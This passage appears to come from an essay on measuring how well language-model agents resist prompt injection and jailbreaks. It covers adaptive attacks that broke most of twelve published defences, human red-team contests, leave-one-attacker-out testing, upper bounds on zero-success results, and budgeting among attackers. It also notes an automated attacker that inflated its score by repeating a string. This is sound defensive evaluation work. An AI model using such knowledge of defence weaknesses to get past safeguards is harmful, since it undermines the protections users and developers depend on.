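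If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took 200, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, or repeated attempts must resemble one another. Either way, 200 attempts on one scenario give less information than one attempt on each of 200 scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card, adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on the older Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in coding. Opus 4.8 may be easier to attack, but a stronger test attacker would produce the same pattern.

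The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Low rates are stronger evidence of robustness if the test attackers differ from the ones used in training, so a system card is most useful when it describes both sets of attackers.

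### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or human testers. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded.

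They also compared a fixed, prewritten attack with the search on 80 AgentDojo tasks. The search could query the target up to 800 times per task. These are some of the results, as the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded:

| System | Fixed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, which filters inputs | 0% | 71% |
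| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, which checks the agent's actions | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, trained on attacks | 5% | 96% |

The first four systems all scored perfectly against the fixed attack, even though the search broke one of them almost twice as often as another. The search also needed few queries when it succeeded, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the system.

Three of the 12 defences, including Meta-SecAlign, trained the model on attacks, and adaptive attacks broke all three almost every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classification, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed. This is an inference from another field, but the SecPO results support it for language models.

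### What human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. They compared the participants with the automated search on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and, in most cases, a defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the group's advantage came largely from having many people, who could differ in skill and ideas. The search had one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped it considerably. A fairer comparison would give many varied automated attackers the same number of attempts as the people.

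The unit makes a big difference here too. The share of individual submissions that succeeded ranged from 0% to 44% across the contest's defended systems. A developer who looked only at the average submission would have concluded that some of these systems were nearly safe.

Human judgement is also useful for checking results. One of the reinforcement-learning attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so the higher score was little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

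### Leaving one attacker out

Suppose a developer has four attackers, A to D. It trains one copy of the model against B, C and D and tests it on A, then does the same with each of the others left out. Finally, it trains a model on all four and develops a fresh attacker against that finished model. Here are some invented success rates:

| Attacker left out | Familiar attackers | Attacker left out of training |
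|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% |
| B | 2% | 10% |
| C | 3% | 14% |
| D | 1% | 42% |
| Average | 2% | 18% |

The fresh attacker succeeds 35% of the time.

The 2% shows that the model learned to resist the attacks it trained on. The 18% estimates how well this kind of training prepares a model for another, broadly similar attacker. It does not measure the final model, which has trained on all four.

The average also hides attacker D's 42%, which suggests that D does something the other three do not. Removing D from training would weaken the system's robustness, whereas training on B, C and D already protects well against A. But if A and B were near-copies, each would look unnecessary only because the other was still in training. Attackers trained only for success often settle on the same few strategies, so the developer should also try leaving out whole families of attack.

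The 35% success rate is the best guide to how the final model would fare against a determined attacker, though a better attacker might exceed it. The gap between 18% and 35% could arise because the fresh attacker adapted to the final model or because it was stronger to begin with. To find out, the developer could use the same method to develop attacks against the original model, then try them unchanged on the final one. If those attacks succeeded 20% of the time, most of the gap would come from adaptation.

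All these figures need a baseline. If D succeeded 45% of the time before any training, training on the other three barely helped, but if it succeeded 90% of the time, that training cut its success rate by more than half.

The number of tasks also matters. With 40 tasks per test, success rates of 18% and 35% mean about 7 and 14 successes, a difference that could be due to chance. With 200 tasks, they mean 36 and 70, which is much harder to explain by chance. After using the held-out results to choose a training method, the developer needs another unused attacker for an unbiased test.

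### Reading a score of zero

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a substantial success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 40 trials the bound is 7.2%. A system that fails 7% of the time would still pass all 40 about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

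| Independent trials, no successes | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row matches the number of browser scenarios in the Opus 5 test. The bound applies to that test only if the scenarios are independent and resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. Forty rewordings of one attack on one task are not independent, so they should be counted as closer to one trial than to 40.

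More trials can't make up for a weak attacker. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed on all 80 tasks, which puts an upper bound of 3.7% on that attack's success rate on similar tasks, but the search then succeeded on 75%.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between stronger attackers, more varied ones and human testers.

The best argument for starting with strong attackers is that weak ones produce reassuring test results and poor training data. The SecPO results support this directly, and results from image classifiers are consistent with it. OpenAI adds that attackers built on its newest models improve as those models do. However, PIPETTE showed that training against the attacker with more successes can leave the learner less robust, and the Go experiments showed that even a long series of capable attackers can keep returning to one strategy.

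Adding a new attacker is worthwhile when it finds failures that the existing ones miss. In Google's results, Beam Search and TAP gave opposite impressions of the same model, which shows why a developer needs more than one method for testing. The evidence that variety improves training is more limited and comes mainly from PIPETTE. Splitting a fixed budget among many attackers may do less harm than it seemed to do in robot control, because attacker models start with general language ability. This is an inference that the robot studies did not test.

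Human testers can notice possibilities that nobody built into an automated attacker. In Google's own tests of Gemini, people found the first successful attacks. But people are slow and can be expensive, and their skill varies widely. The contest's prizes for the top seven participants came to $14,600, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge, while Google's automated methods could produce a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

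Results from human testers also go out of date as new versions are released. The Fable 5 card appeared on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9, with version 5.1 in between. A developer can rerun an automated attacker on each new version, but would have to hire people again. Google found that manual testing alone could not keep up with its models.

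One way to divide a testing budget among attackers is to spend it in stages and count the new strategies found at each stage, ignoring rewordings of known ones. Suppose a strong attacker finds 12 strategies with the first $20,000 and two more with the next $20,000. If a different attacker finds eight with $20,000, five of them new, the next $20,000 is better spent on that attacker. If human testers then find only three new strategies for the same amount, but one of them lets an attacker move money, the human testers may still be the best investment. The count will be unreliable if the attackers share a blind spot, as separately built Go programs did.

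The developer should also set aside part of the budget for held-out attackers. Automated attackers can test the many earlier versions, so it makes sense to save some of the human testing for the finished product, including its filters and permissions. Automated attacks can then start from the ones people find. Nasr and colleagues studied people as testers, not as a source of training data, so it is also an inference that this last step would help training.
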